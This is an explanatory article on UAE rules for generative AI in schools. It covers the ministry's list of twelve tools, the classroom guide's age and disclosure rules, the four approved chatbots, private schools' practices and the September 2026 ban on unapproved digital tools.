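# The UAE education ministry's list of 12 AI tools for schools

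## Schools in the UAE and AI as a school subject before 2026

On 26 November 2026, the UAE Ministry of Education and the office of the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence published a guide for parents on AI in education, according to a report by the state news agency WAM, carried in Al Bayan as *التربية" تطلق دليلاً وطنياً لأولياء الأمور حول الذكاء الاصطناعي في التعليم* (2026). The guide lists twelve AI tools: Canva, ImagineArt, Suno, Lovable, Perplexity, NotebookLM, Manus, Falcon, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT 5 and Copilot. *From ChatGPT to Canva* (Ata, 2026) presented them as tools for teachers and pupils to use in classroom work, although the guide is addressed to parents.

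A ministry list of AI tools can bind some schools more than others, depending on who governs them, and most pupils in the UAE attend schools that the ministry does not run.

### Who governs the schools

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. The federal education ministry runs the state-funded government schools, from kindergarten to Grade 12. Private schools charge fees and offer many curricula, including British, American, Indian and the ministry's own.

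According to Education Profiles' country profile, *Non-State Actors in Education*, the education ministry directly oversees private schools in the four northern emirates of Ajman, Fujairah, Ras Al Khaimah and Umm Al Quwain. Elsewhere it has delegated that power to local regulators: the Department of Education and Knowledge (ADEK) in Abu Dhabi, the Knowledge and Human Development Authority (KHDA) in Dubai and the Sharjah Private Education Authority. The government's web pages differ on the ministry's role in Dubai. According to the UAE Government's *Licensing private educational institutes*, KHDA registers the emirate's private schools, but according to its *Private schools in the UAE*, the ministry licenses them and KHDA inspects them. The first account matches the country profile and is probably the current one, since the second page also gives a long-outdated count of Dubai's pupils.

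For the school year 2026-27 the ministry expected more than 1.277 million pupils in over 1,180 schools, as Aletihad's *Ministry of Education announces readiness of education system for 2026-2027 academic year* (2026) reported. The ministry did not split that total by sector, so the shares have to come from separate counts:

- Dubai's private schools had 406,563 pupils at the start of the year, according to Saseendran (2026), in *KHDA*.
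- Sharjah's private schools had more than 204,000, a figure from Saseendran (2026), in *Record 1.27 million UAE students to go back to school*.
- Government schools had 286,550 pupils in 2020, by the count in Education Profiles, and over 290,000 in a later year, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *Over 290000 UAE public school students set for new academic year*.

The private schools of Dubai and Sharjah alone therefore teach almost half of the country's pupils. If the government schools have stayed near 300,000, they teach a little under a quarter. The rest attend private schools in Abu Dhabi and the northern emirates. (The figure of 279,000 that Saseendran gives for Abu Dhabi counts the pupils whom school buses serve, so it is no guide to enrolment.)

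The ministry also has authority over private schools. Federal Decree-Law 18 of 2020 on private education governs them across the country, and the UAE Government's *Regulation of private schools* summarises their duties under it. A private school must employ licensed staff, send annual reports to the ministry or the local authority, and follow the code of conduct that either body issues. It needs permission to make significant changes to its curriculum and approval to raise fees. The duty most relevant to AI is to comply with any additional requirements that the ministry or the local education authority sets. The ministry could use this provision to bind a private school in Dubai to a rule about chatbots. Whether a given ministry document is such a requirement or only advice depends on its wording.

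The ministry's policies vary in which schools they cover. Its 2025-26 calendar applied to both government and private schools, with one day's difference for private schools in Sharjah, according to the Khaleej Times article *UAE*. Its school evaluation programme, which started in the first semester of 2026-27, covers government schools and private schools licensed by the ministry. That wording seems to exclude most private schools in Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Sharjah.

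### Generative AI, language models, chatbots and agents

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. The term is narrower than AI, which also includes programs that sort or predict, such as spam filters.

A language model is the trained system that produces a chatbot's text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue, and then train it further to give useful answers. Likely text is not always true, and a model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a correct one. The parents' guide therefore includes advice on checking the accuracy of the tools' output, Al Bayan reports.

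A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in conversation. The company that runs a chatbot can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name, so a school that vetted a chatbot in September may have pupils using a different model by spring.

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by itself, for instance by browsing websites or writing and running code. A chatbot asked about a class trip to a museum writes a plan, while an agent may look up the opening hours, fill in the booking form and submit it. A teacher who supervises an agent has to watch what it does as well as what it writes.

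The November list mixes these categories. Ata describes Falcon as a language model developed in the UAE and Claude as a chatbot and assistant. Pupils can use a language model only through a product built on it, so naming a model does not specify which product a school would use.

### The AI subject in government schools

When the parents' guide appeared, government schools had been teaching about AI for just over a year. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's Vice President and Ruler of Dubai, had announced in May 2025 that AI would become a subject at every stage of government schooling, including kindergarten. He wanted pupils to understand the data and algorithms behind AI, its applications and risks, and its connection to society. The National's *In a world shaped by technology* (2025), a comment piece in favour of the plan, presented it as consistent with the moral education that UAE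 schools introduced in 2018 for pupils from the age of six.

The ministry's announcement of 4 May, in Aletihad's *Ministry of Education introduces AI curriculum in public schools* (2025), divided the subject into seven areas:

1. foundational concepts
2. data and algorithms
3. software use
4. ethical awareness
5. real-world applications
6. innovation and project design
7. policies and community engagement

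According to Al Bayan's summary, the 2026 parents' guide keeps the seven areas under slightly different names. It adds machine learning to data and algorithms, adds fairness to ethics, replaces community engagement with "responsibility", and changes software use to the use of smart tools. Only this last area is directly about using products like the 12 listed tools, and a pupil could learn much of the rest without using a chatbot.

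Kindergarten children meet AI through stories, play and visual activities. The ministry divides the grades after kindergarten into three stages called cycles. In Cycle 1, pupils compare machines with humans and look at applications of AI. In Cycle 2, they design and evaluate AI systems and learn about algorithms and bias. In Cycle 3, which leads up to university and work, they learn "command engineering" (presumably prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests to an AI system) and work through simulated real-world situations. The early units can be taught without generative AI, so starting the subject in kindergarten does not conflict with the ministry's later rule, of February 2026, that bars pupils who are under 13 or below Grade 7 from using it.

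The ministry added no teaching hours for AI. Designated teachers cover it within an existing subject, Computing, Creative Design and Innovation, and the ministry promised them guides with activities, models and lesson plans. AI must therefore take time from the subject's other content, and the ministry did not say in its announcement how many lessons it would get. Around 1,000 teachers were to teach AI in 2025-26, according to Gulf News' *New school year begins with focus on student readiness* (2025). For some 290,000 pupils, that is one teacher for every 290, or about twelve classes of 24. One teacher can cover that many classes once or twice a week, but hardly more often.

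The ministry began the project with four partners: the commercial AI developers Presight and AI71, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and the Emirates College for Advanced Education. The announcement did not say what each partner would contribute. A year later, in August 2026, the ministry expanded teacher training with a national AI capacity-building programme, designed with Hamdan Bin Mohammed Smart University, and Afaq, a programme with the Emirates College for Advanced Education to give teachers AI skills.

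During AI's first year as a school subject, the ministry was also testing the effects of using fewer screens in schools. It compared two groups among 2,500 pupils in nine government schools and, according to Aletihad, reported better results in mathematics, science and Arabic in the non-digital classrooms, along with better behaviour and concentration. This is weak evidence because the findings are preliminary, they come from the ministry's own study, and the announcement gave no effect sizes and did not explain how the ministry formed the groups. The study does indicate that the ministry did not think teaching about AI required more digital work in every lesson.

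The May 2025 announcement covered only government schools, and in November 2026 Al Bayan still described the curriculum as one that government schools had taught since 2025-26.

### The child digital safety law

The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (26) of 2025 Regarding Child Digital Safety* (2025) came into force on 1 January 2026 and covers children in both sectors. It falls under the Ministry of Family, not the Ministry of Education, and defines a child as anyone under 18.

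The law places duties on internet service providers, digital platforms and "child caregivers", meaning parents, guardians and others legally entrusted with a child's care. It covers any platform that operates in the UAE or directs its service at users there, including those run by foreign companies. It sets no duties specifically for schools, although a school that runs a platform for its pupils could fall under the platform rules, which apply to both public and private bodies.

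The law does not mention chatbots, so whether they count as digital platforms is a matter of interpretation. It refers to artificial intelligence once, as a means by which platforms might detect harmful material. Its definition of a digital platform refers to interaction and communication "among users", which fits a social network better than a program that converses with one person. However, the law's list of examples is expressly open-ended and includes websites, smart applications and search engines, and a search engine does not connect its users with one another either. The better reading seems to be that the law covers chatbots that children use.

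Parents must monitor their children's digital activity and use parental control tools, while respecting the independence that suits the child's age. They must not open accounts for a child on platforms that are unsuitable for the child's age or lack the required protections. They also must not let a child use someone else's account if the account or its content is unsuitable for the child's age. This matters for AI tools at home, since the easiest way for a ten-year-old to reach a chatbot is through a parent's login. Parents must also explain to their children the risks of excessive or unsafe use, and report harmful content to the authorities immediately.

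Platforms must set children's accounts to the highest level of privacy by default, verify age, filter content and regulate targeted advertising. They must also give parents tools to limit daily use and impose breaks, and disable features that encourage excessive engagement. The law leaves the Cabinet to classify platforms by risk, which determines how much of this applies to each service. In a separate decision later issued in 2026, the Cabinet barred children under 15 from holding personal social media accounts, according to the UAE Government's online guidance on children's digital safety. That decision concerns posting, commenting and joining public groups, so it may not cover chatbots.

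Authorities can block or close a platform that breaks the rules. The Cabinet decides the scale of other administrative penalties. The law's text contains no fine for parents whose lack of oversight endangers a child, although The Week's *The UAE’s AI child-safety push* said they face heavy fines. Those the law already covered when it was issued have a year from its entry into force to comply, until the start of 2027, unless the Cabinet extends the deadline. The parents' guide came out about five weeks before that date.

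The strictest provisions concern the data of children under 13. Article 7 of the UAE Government's text forbids platforms to collect, process, publish or share this data unless they meet all of the following conditions. A parent must have given explicit, documented and verifiable consent, and must be able to withdraw it easily, with no ill effect on the child. The platform must explain clearly what it collects and why, and limit access to the data to the minimum the service needs. It may not use the data for commercial purposes or targeted advertising, or track the child's account beyond the purpose the parent agreed to. The ban does not apply from the age of 13, but the general data protection law of 2021 still does, as does the platforms' duty to apply data protection features suited to each age group.

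The Cabinet can exempt educational platforms from the ban by resolution, provided there are measures to protect children's safety and privacy, a condition that the UAE Government (2025) repeated in its official summary. Describing a product as educational does not make it exempt, and neither does a place on an education ministry's list of tools. Without a Cabinet resolution, a platform needs a parent's consent before it collects what an eleven-year-old types about herself, even if she is doing homework.

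## February 2026: the classroom rules and the first four tools

The ministry's rules for chatbots in schools became public in February 2026, about halfway through the AI subject's first year. They are in a manual called *Safe and Responsible Use of Generative AI in Classrooms* (the classroom guide), which has an annex naming four tools: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude.

Press reports are the main public source for the guide's wording. One of the earliest, Platinumlist's *UAE Bans Use of Generative AI in Schools for Students under 13* (2026), appeared on the ticketing company's blog on 12 February. Ata's *UAE sets strict new rules on generative AI in schools* gives the fullest account in English. Education Middle East's *UAE issues new AI guidelines for schools, use for under-13 students* (2026) has nearly the same text, so it adds little independent confirmation. Communicate Online's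 *UAE Bans AI Use for Students Under 13 in Schools* has more detail on supervision and penalties.

Platinumlist counts 25 rules. The prohibitions in these reports come to about 25 if one counts each separately, and they fall into eight groups:

| What the rules protect | What they forbid |
|---|---|
| Younger children | Pupils who are under 13 or below Grade 7 may not use generative AI. |
| Honesty in schoolwork | Pupils may not present AI-generated work as their own without disclosure or the teacher's prior approval. They may not copy or reword AI output without showing that they understand it, leave a task entirely to AI, or use AI to cheat or to help others cheat. |
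| Exams | Pupils may not use generative AI in formal exams or official assessments. |
| Teacher supervision | Pupils may not use AI unsupervised, or in a lesson without clear guidance from the teacher. They may not rely only on AI content that no teacher has reviewed. Teachers may not use AI content in class before checking that it is accurate, suits the pupils' age and fits the approved learning objectives. |
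| Suitable content | Nobody may create or share material that contradicts the country's religious, cultural or national values. The same goes for indecent, violent or psychologically harmful material, hate speech, misinformation, and anything that encourages illegal, unsafe or unethical behaviour. Content also needs a clear educational purpose and the teacher's consent or supervision. |
| Personal data | Nobody may enter or upload data about pupils, teachers or parents, including names, photographs, recordings, identity details and contact information. The rules also forbid deepfakes (fabricated images, sound or video of real people), impersonation, spreading sensitive information about others, opening confidential school documents, and using AI to record or transcribe lessons without everyone's explicit consent. |
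| Copyright | Nobody may circulate protected material without the owner's permission. |
| Network security | Nobody may use unapproved generative AI platforms in class, get round the school's firewall, use a virtual private network (VPN) to evade its restrictions, or create external accounts for pupils without permission. |

Many of the classroom rules would apply equally to a search engine or a phone camera. The rules specific to generative AI cover age, disclosure, supervision and approved platforms, and these are also the hardest to interpret.

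### The age rule

A pupil must be at least 13 and in Grade 7 or above.

Children in the UAE usually start Grade 1 at six and Grade 7 at twelve, which means the age test nearly always decides who can use a chatbot. Most Grade 7 pupils are too young in September but old enough by June, so a teacher who plans a chatbot lesson for January has to check birthdays. The grade test makes a difference only for pupils who are older than their classmates, such as a 13-year-old repeating Grade 6.

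Reports differ on the grade. Ata and Education Middle East write "Year 7", while Platinumlist and the Bahraini news site GDN Online, which cites the Arabic daily Emarat Al Youm, write "Grade 7". These are different classes, because Year 7 in a British-curriculum school corresponds to Grade 6. "Grade 7" is probably right, since the ministry numbers its own classes in grades, but only the ministry's text could confirm this. The difference has little practical effect, because pupils in a British Year 7 are 11 or 12 and the age test excludes them either way.

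None of the reports mentions an exception for parental consent or close supervision. But the rule seems to cover only use by pupils, so a Grade 3 teacher could still make a worksheet with a chatbot, provided she checks that it is accurate and suitable for eight-year-olds. The rule also affects the AI subject. Pupils in Cycle 2 (Grades 5 to 8) learn to evaluate AI systems, and in Grades 5 and 6 they must do this without using generative AI.

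According to Ata, the ministry wants to protect younger learners from possible harm to their education or behaviour, and to preserve early learning based on interaction, creativity and independent skills. These are reasons for an age limit, but they do not explain why it should be 13 rather than 11 or 15.

The age of 13 comes from American privacy law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. This applies to services aimed at children, and to other services when they know that a user is under 13. Because it is a nuisance to check that the person consenting is the parent, many general services found it easier to set a minimum age of 13 in their terms. The American threshold therefore concerns who can agree to data collection, and isn't based on a finding about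 the age at which children can learn well with a chatbot.

In September 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, called on governments to regulate generative AI in education, including through age limits, according to UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools*. Its guidance gave 13 as the minimum age, which brought that number into the debate about AI in schools. UNESCO noted that ChatGPT had the same limit, but that there was a worldwide debate about raising it to 16, according to Euronews (2023). It pointed out that many rules protecting minors online predated the technology, and it asked countries to debate publicly the right age for "independent conversations" with generative AI. The ministry's rule is broader, since it also excludes a class of twelve-year-olds using a chatbot with their teacher.

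By 2026 the UAE also had a domestic reason to choose 13. Its child digital safety law, issued on 1 October 2025 according to the law firm Kennedys' *Strengthening child safety online*, uses the same age as the threshold for parental consent to data collection. An outright ban for under-13s lets schools avoid the question of consent. The press reports do not link the age rule to this law or to UNESCO, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

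The age limit may change. Under the law's text, published by the UAE Government, the Cabinet is to set restrictions for different age groups when it classifies platforms by risk, and chatbots could be given a different limit. The ministry's language had also become milder by late November, when الاتحاد's *«التربية والتعليم» توصي باستخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي من سن 13 عاماً* (2026) reported that it recommended generative AI from age 13.

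### Approval, homework and exams

GDN Online reports that pupils can include "approved" AI-generated text in coursework if they can show a thorough understanding of it.

It is less clear what a pupil has to do to get that approval. Ata and Communicate Online say she may not submit AI work as her own "without disclosure or prior teacher approval", which could mean that either one is enough. Platinumlist says she must tell the teacher and get approval. The stricter reading is safer for the pupil and fits the rest of the guide better. The guide requires teachers to guide pupils' use of chatbots, which a teacher can't do if she first learns of it from a note on the finished essay.

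The supervision requirement is hard to reconcile with homework. Communicate Online reports a ban on using AI tools in unsupervised settings, and a pupil doing homework alone is surely unsupervised. Yet GDN Online says the ministry's decision allows generative AI for homework, and Khaleej Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini in UAE classrooms* (2026) reported that many private schools were already allowing it. Both accounts can be right only if setting the terms beforehand and reviewing the work afterwards counts as supervision. The ministry returned to the question in November with guidelines on assignments and projects, as Halawa reported in *UAE issues AI guidelines for school assignments and projects* (2026).

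To apply the test of understanding, teachers have to talk to the pupil about the work or have her write about the same subject in class. Software that claims to detect AI-written text is of little use here, because the rule permits such text when the teacher has approved it and the pupil understands it.

The ban in exams is simpler, and none of the reports mentions an exception. However, the phrase "official assessments" is unclear. It could include a project that counts towards the final mark, and a pupil then could not use AI for it even with her teacher's approval. Schools would do well to settle this before they set the project.

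### Personal data and accounts

The classroom guide bans entering personal data about pupils of any age, teachers or parents, whereas the strictest data rules in the child digital safety law have an age limit. The guide's ban applies to the person using the tool, while the law regulates the platform that receives the data. A teacher may not paste a class list into Copilot and ask it to sort the pupils into groups, but she can ask for a plan with 24 numbered places and fill in the names herself.

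Everyone involved must explicitly consent before anyone uses AI to record or transcribe a classroom discussion, so a single refusal is enough to prevent it.

The reports leave unclear how the rules apply to pupils' accounts. Opening an account usually requires an email address, but nobody may enter contact information. Taken literally, that rule would keep pupils out of any tool that requires a login, including those on the ministry's list. More likely, the ministry meant the rule to cover what people type or upload in a conversation, and dealt with signing up in its separate rule on accounts. But the reports differ on that rule. In Ata's version, nobody may create external accounts for pupils without permission, and this would include ChatGPT accounts. In Platinumlist's version, schools may not create accounts on unapproved platforms, so ChatGPT would be allowed. Under either version, the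 safest arrangement is probably an account that the school opens and manages for the pupil, as long as the school has any permission it needs.

### The annex and its four tools

The rules ban unapproved platforms, and the annex lists the approved ones. Ata's *Which AI tools can students use in UAE schools?*, which draws on Emarat Al Youm, names the four as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. SceneNow's *Four AI Platforms Approved for Use in UAE Schools* lists the same four.

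The names of the approved tools seem to have reached the press a little later than the prohibitions, since reports from 12 and 14 February mention unapproved platforms without naming any approved ones. On 25 February, Khaleej Times listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as approved for supervised use, along with Leonardo AI and Gizmo AI, which do not appear in Ata's and SceneNow's descriptions of the annex.

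The ministry said it chose the tools because they are among the most widely recognised in the field and are advanced at understanding and producing natural language. This is true, but these are weak grounds for choosing software for 13-year-olds, because a famous and fluent tool can still have unsuitable data terms or respond badly to a child in distress. Neither Ata nor SceneNow describes any tests, scoring or review of the companies' terms, and the ministry does not appear to have published a vetting method for the four. According to the technology site tbreak, the ministry gave criteria in September 2026 for digital learning tools in government schools, including child protection and data privacy, but this does not show that it had applied them to these chatbots in February.

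The names in the annex are also broad. "Copilot" covers a whole family of Microsoft products, and a chatbot's data terms can depend on whether the pupil has a consumer or school account. The reports on the annex do not specify which versions the ministry meant or cover the companies' own age limits, which may differ from the ministry's. The list may also have been out of date from the start. In September, *4 منصات ذكاء اصطناعي للتعلّم والتدريس في مدارس خاصة* (إبراهيم, 2026) listed the four tools that private schools on the ministry's curriculum had adopted, and one of them was "Bing AI/Copilot". Microsoft had dropped the Bing name from its chatbot in late 2023. If the schools took the name from the annex, the ministry was probably working from older material.

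Schools and teachers may not rely solely on what the four tools produce, and a human must review all of it. In a lesson where 24 pupils each have a chatbot open, the teacher cannot read every answer before the pupil does, so in practice she can review only what the pupils keep or hand in.

Pupils must check that the information is accurate, cite sources "where appropriate" and follow the rules on academic integrity. Ata does not explain whether pupils should cite the chatbot or the source they used to confirm the information. Citing that source is much more useful for a fact, because a chatbot may give another reader a different answer to the same question. The chatbot's part in the work belongs in the disclosure to the teacher.

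The ministry said it would update the guidance regularly as the technology and schools' needs changed. Neither report on the annex gives a timetable or says whether the ministry would review a tool again when its developer replaced the model behind it.

### A Grade 8 history essay

Suppose that a Grade 8 pupil has to write an essay on why the Gulf's pearl trade collapsed around 1930, and that she wants help from a chatbot. She is 13, so she passes both tests of the age rule. (A classmate who had skipped a year and was still 12 would not.)

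The pupil should first ask her teacher, who has to decide whether the essay is an official assessment. If it is, she must write it without AI. If it is ordinary coursework, the teacher can allow one of the four tools and say what it may be used for, such as explaining cultured pearls or finding objections to a draft argument.

Gemini's answer might correctly attribute the ruin of the pearl trade to the combination of cheap cultured pearls from Japan and the Great Depression, and also include a figure for the number of pearling boats in Dubai. That figure may be invented, so she has to look it up in a book or on a museum's website and cite that source, or leave the figure out if she cannot confirm it.

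She then tells her teacher what the chatbot contributed. To keep a paragraph it wrote, she needs approval and must be able to explain the paragraph in her own words. She must disclose it even if she rewords it.

There are several things that she may not upload:

- Her draft, if it still has her name and class at the top. She can delete these first.
- A recording of her father talking about his grandfather's years as a diver, because the ban covers parents' data, including audio.
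- A confidential marking guide that she has found on the school's network. Opening it without permission is already a breach.

A scanned chapter of her textbook is a harder case, because the copyright rule forbids circulating protected material without permission, and it is debatable whether giving a chapter to a chatbot counts as circulation. She can avoid the question by asking about the chapter's subject instead. A generated picture of a diver's death could also cause trouble, even in a serious essay, because the content rules cover violent imagery and the reports mention no exception for history.

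If a pupil hands in a chatbot's paragraph as their own, the school is to deal with it under the existing Student Conduct Management Regulations and other ministry guidelines, Communicate Online reports. The press reports give no scale of penalties for misusing AI, so it is unclear whether a first offence leads to a warning, a lost mark or something worse. The outcome will depend on how the school classifies the offence. Handing in an undisclosed AI paragraph resembles copying from a classmate, while using a VPN to reach a blocked chatbot is also a breach of network security. The conduct regulations apply to pupils, so a teacher who pasted the class's names into a chatbot would presumably be subject to the rules for staff.

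The breach may be hard to prove. The teacher can ask the pupil to explain the paragraph, and being unable to explain it is itself a breach. But if the pupil explains it well, the teacher still does not know who wrote it.

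## How schools applied the rules, and the September 2026 ban on unapproved digital tools

Within two weeks of the first press reports on the classroom guide, some private schools were openly using tools other than the four in its annex.

### Private schools' choice of tools

On 25 February 2026, Khaleej Times quoted staff at four private schools and listed platforms approved for supervised use by pupils, including Leonardo AI, which generates images, and Gizmo AI, which turns notes into flashcards and quizzes. The newspaper did not say who had approved the platforms, but it was probably the schools. Jamie Efford, principal of Dubai Schools Al Khawaneej, said that Dubai's regulator, KHDA, had no "approved or centrally issued list" of AI platforms. His school therefore reviews each platform itself.

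Two other Dubai schools have put their rules in writing, in Delhi Private School Dubai's *AI Policy* (2022), which the school has since revised, and Dubai Scholars' *AI Policy* (2026). The five schools' arrangements differ a good deal:

| School | Tools | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai Schools Al Khawaneej | MagicSchool AI, Copilot | Older primary pupils explore MagicSchool AI in structured sessions. Staff use Copilot for planning and feedback. |
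| Dubai British School, Jumeirah Park | Copilot, ChatGPT, Canva for Education, MagicSchool | Only staff may use ChatGPT. A teacher leads any use by pupils. |
| Woodlem British School, Ajman | "Education-grade" platforms, not named | Pupils use only accounts that the school manages. Primary pupils do not use generative tools independently. |
| Delhi Private School Dubai | Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude | Pupils follow their teacher's guidance and cite the AI's contribution. |
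| Dubai Scholars | Any tool that passes the school's review | Senior leaders and the data protection lead must both approve a tool, after a check for risk and bias. |

Dubai British School does not let pupils use ChatGPT, a stricter rule than the ministry's. It is more permissive than the ministry on Canva and MagicSchool, a set of generative AI tools for schools, since neither is in the annex.

The sessions at Dubai Schools Al Khawaneej are harder to reconcile with the age rule. The oldest primary pupils are about 11, and press reports on the rule mention no exception for supervised use. Efford's school does not let younger pupils use generative AI independently, so perhaps a teacher types the requests. If the pupils type them, the sessions break the age rule unless it does not apply to private schools in Dubai.

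Delhi Private School teaches an Indian curriculum and answers to KHDA, yet it permits the four tools "As per UAE Ministry Guidance". The policy's revision date is September 2025, but the school probably added the list later, since the press first reported the annex in February 2026. إبراهيم reported that private schools in several emirates that teach the ministry's curriculum had adopted the same four tools by mid-September. The annex thus had some influence beyond government schools, but it did not keep other tools out.

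### Homework, projects and marking

Heads and teachers at schools on the ministry's curriculum told إبراهيم that adopting the four tools had led them to redesign homework, projects and assessment for 2026-27, partly to catch ready-made answers. Waleed Lafi, one of those interviewed, said that pupils needed the teacher's direct permission to use the platforms. Sharifa Ali said that any help from a permitted tool had to be transparent and specific. Issa Al Radwan said that families do not object to the tools but want clear rules on what is allowed and what counts as cheating. Their request is fair, because press accounts of the ministry's rules leave much unclear about disclosure and approval.

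The policy at Dubai Scholars is more detailed. Pupils must declare how they used AI in key work. Teachers may question them in spot checks or follow-up conversations, and the staff who lead assessment review doubtful cases. The school also uses detection software such as Turnitin and GPTZero, but does not accept the result as the only proof of misconduct. This is sensible, because detectors sometimes flag text that pupils wrote themselves. For tests, the school relies on live supervision, questions in random order, and locked browsers, which stop pupils from opening anything else.

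Schools have also set their own penalties, so the same undisclosed use of AI could be punished differently from one school to another. At Dubai Scholars, a first offence leads to "educational follow-up", with stronger responses for repeat offences. Delhi Private School Dubai sends pupils who misuse AI to ethics workshops and may give them zero for the assignment or exam.

David Jones, principal of Springdales School Dubai, told Khaleej Times that his teachers use AI to plan lessons and analyse assessments. He added that it cannot understand the personal circumstances behind a child's performance.

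The ministry was also giving more weight to projects, which are harder than exams to protect from undisclosed AI use. According to The Week (2026), a new model of project-based learning and assessment was to start in Grade 7 in Arabic, English, mathematics and science, and to reach 366 public and private schools and more than 129,000 pupils. The pupil total must include other grades, because the country averages fewer than 100,000 pupils per grade. Grade 7 is also the first grade in which the age rule permits chatbots, so the unclear scope of the ban on AI in "official assessments" matters from the first year of the new model.

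Under the ministry's assessment policy for 2026-27, four levels of staff review pupils' grades: the teacher, the principal, the director of the local cluster of schools and the ministry's examinations department. Teachers also compare their marking across all grades and subjects. These reviews can show that one teacher marks more generously than another, but not who wrote an essay.

### Devices and networks

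In the first week of the new school year, the daily Emarat Al Youm reported that schools had tightened access to generative AI tools, paying special attention to pupils under 13, and had set rules for devices and networks. But the heads, teachers and technology specialists it interviewed did not think blocking would be enough, because there are many tools and pupils can reach them on their own devices and networks outside school. They wanted schools to manage how pupils use the tools. Ghadeer Abu Shamat, the head of GEMS Al Khaleej International School, said that with younger pupils this takes more than sending out instructions.

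A school's filter works only on the school's network, so a pupil with a phone and mobile data can get round it without any technical skill. Schools can also control the accounts they manage, at home as well as in class, by choosing the settings or closing an account. Woodlem British School lets pupils use only accounts that it manages, and Dubai British School keeps Copilot inside its own Microsoft 365 system. However, a school cannot stop a pupil from opening a separate account on a consumer chatbot.

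### The ban on unapproved tools

On 5 September 2026, the Arabic daily Al Ittihad reported that the ministry had banned public or free digital learning tools and resources that it had not approved. The ban applies to any organisation or individual inside government schools, which would include outside trainers as well as teachers. It is broader than the February rule on unapproved platforms, which concerned generative AI, so a quiz app or free video library needs approval even if it contains no AI.

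A tool counts as approved if the ministry has formally approved it or put it on its authorised list. The fullest English account is on tbreak, which relays a Gulf News report based on Al Ittihad. Besides safety and privacy, the ministry checks whether a tool:

- fits the national curriculum and encourages active learning, creativity, problem-solving and collaboration
- works on different devices and in both Arabic and English
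- is accessible to pupils with disabilities
- comes with training and continuing technical support

Suppose a Grade 8 science teacher finds a free website where pupils can build electric circuits. Before she can use it in class, two parts of the ministry, the Curriculum and Assessment Sector and the Technical Operations Department, must evaluate it. The report gives no deadline for this. If the review takes until spring, her class will have finished electricity, so most teachers will probably choose a tool already on the list.

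Teachers must also tell the school's coordinator, technical support or administration if a resource shows unsuitable material or raises a safety or privacy concern. The school's leaders then direct classes to approved alternatives.

The four chatbots presumably count as approved, because the annex to the classroom guide lists them, but they do not fit the September criteria well. A reviewer can go through a website of circuit experiments and compare it with the Grade 8 curriculum, but a chatbot gives different answers to different pupils, so the ministry cannot check its content in advance in the same way.

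Earlier rules on remote learning required pupils to use only officially approved platforms, according to Gulf News' *UAE issues 10 rules to keep students safe during remote learning*. The September ban extends this principle to the digital tools teachers bring into the classroom.

### Private schools and Dubai's own rules

The September ban does not seem to reach private schools. Al Ittihad's wording refers to government schools, and tbreak found no private-school ban in the Gulf News report. The ministry can legally impose such a ban on private schools, but nothing in these reports suggests that it did. A teacher at Dubai British School could therefore keep using Canva for Education in September, while a teacher at a government school first had to check whether the ministry had approved it.

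On 1 October 2026, director general Aisha Miran announced that KHDA was developing a standard policy on the ethical use of AI in Dubai's private schools, to be introduced in 2027 (TAG 91.1, *KHDA to launch AI policy for Dubai schools in 2027*). KHDA will write the policy with outside partners and experts. *Dubai schools to receive new rules on AI use for children* (Abigael, 2026) reports that the guidelines will also address when children should begin using technology. KHDA could adopt the ministry's age limit of 13, set different ages for different kinds of use, or leave the choice to schools. Neither report mentions a list of tools.

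Until then, the private schools that teach nearly a third of the country's pupils have no AI policy from their own regulator. However, in November 2026 KHDA introduced a mandatory safeguarding framework for these schools that covers bullying, online grooming, and the misuse of AI and manipulated content, according to Husain's *AI Misuse, online grooming, and abuse*. Schools must have suitable digital safety controls and teach age-appropriate online safety. The head answers directly to KHDA for compliance, and schools have up to 12 months to phase in the changes. The framework gives a school a clear duty to act if a pupil makes a deepfake of a classmate, but Husain's account doesn't mention which chatbots a class may use.

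### An AI curriculum for all schools

On 2 September, three days before the report of the ban, the Cabinet approved an AI curriculum for all public and private schools. Until then, AI had been a subject in government schools only. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, says that a pilot and evaluation in public schools had shown positive results. It does not give figures, what the evaluation measured, a starting date for private schools or the number of lessons. The Cabinet also approved a way to offer the curriculum to education ministries abroad, which seems early for a course that has been in use for one year and has no published results.

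Private schools will have to fit the new curriculum around what they already teach. India's Central Board of Secondary Education, whose curriculum many of them follow, is introducing AI as an elective in Grade 9. In Dubai, KHDA also has a programme with the DP World Foundation and RAISE, an AI education initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The programme covers responsible AI in Grades 6 to 8 and runs until February 2030, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *Dubai scales responsible AI learning across private schools*. Dubai Media Office reports that the partners expect to reach about 80,500 pupils and 3,600 teachers, and will start by designing lessons with teachers from selected schools. A pupil at an Indian school in Dubai might take the national curriculum, the RAISE lessons and the board's elective within four years, with much overlap between them.

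The Cabinet also reviewed a programme to train 22,000 teachers and other educators to use AI in teaching, assessment, lesson planning and curriculum analysis. Using AI in these ways is a different task from teaching the AI subject. If all 22,000 work in government schools, there is one for about every 13 pupils, so the target must be close to the whole teaching staff of those schools.

The ministry had already launched one course in May 2026, with Hamdan Bin Mohammed Smart University, for all teachers in its service. According to the UAE Ministry of Education's *Ministry of Education and Hamdan Bin Mohammed Smart University launch the National* (2026), the course has eight modules that teachers take at their own pace. Its software uses AI to adapt to each teacher and gives immediate feedback on situations from real classrooms. Teachers who finish receive a certificate of participation, which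 does not show whether they can spot errors such as an invented date in a chatbot's answer.

### Books and pens in Grade 6

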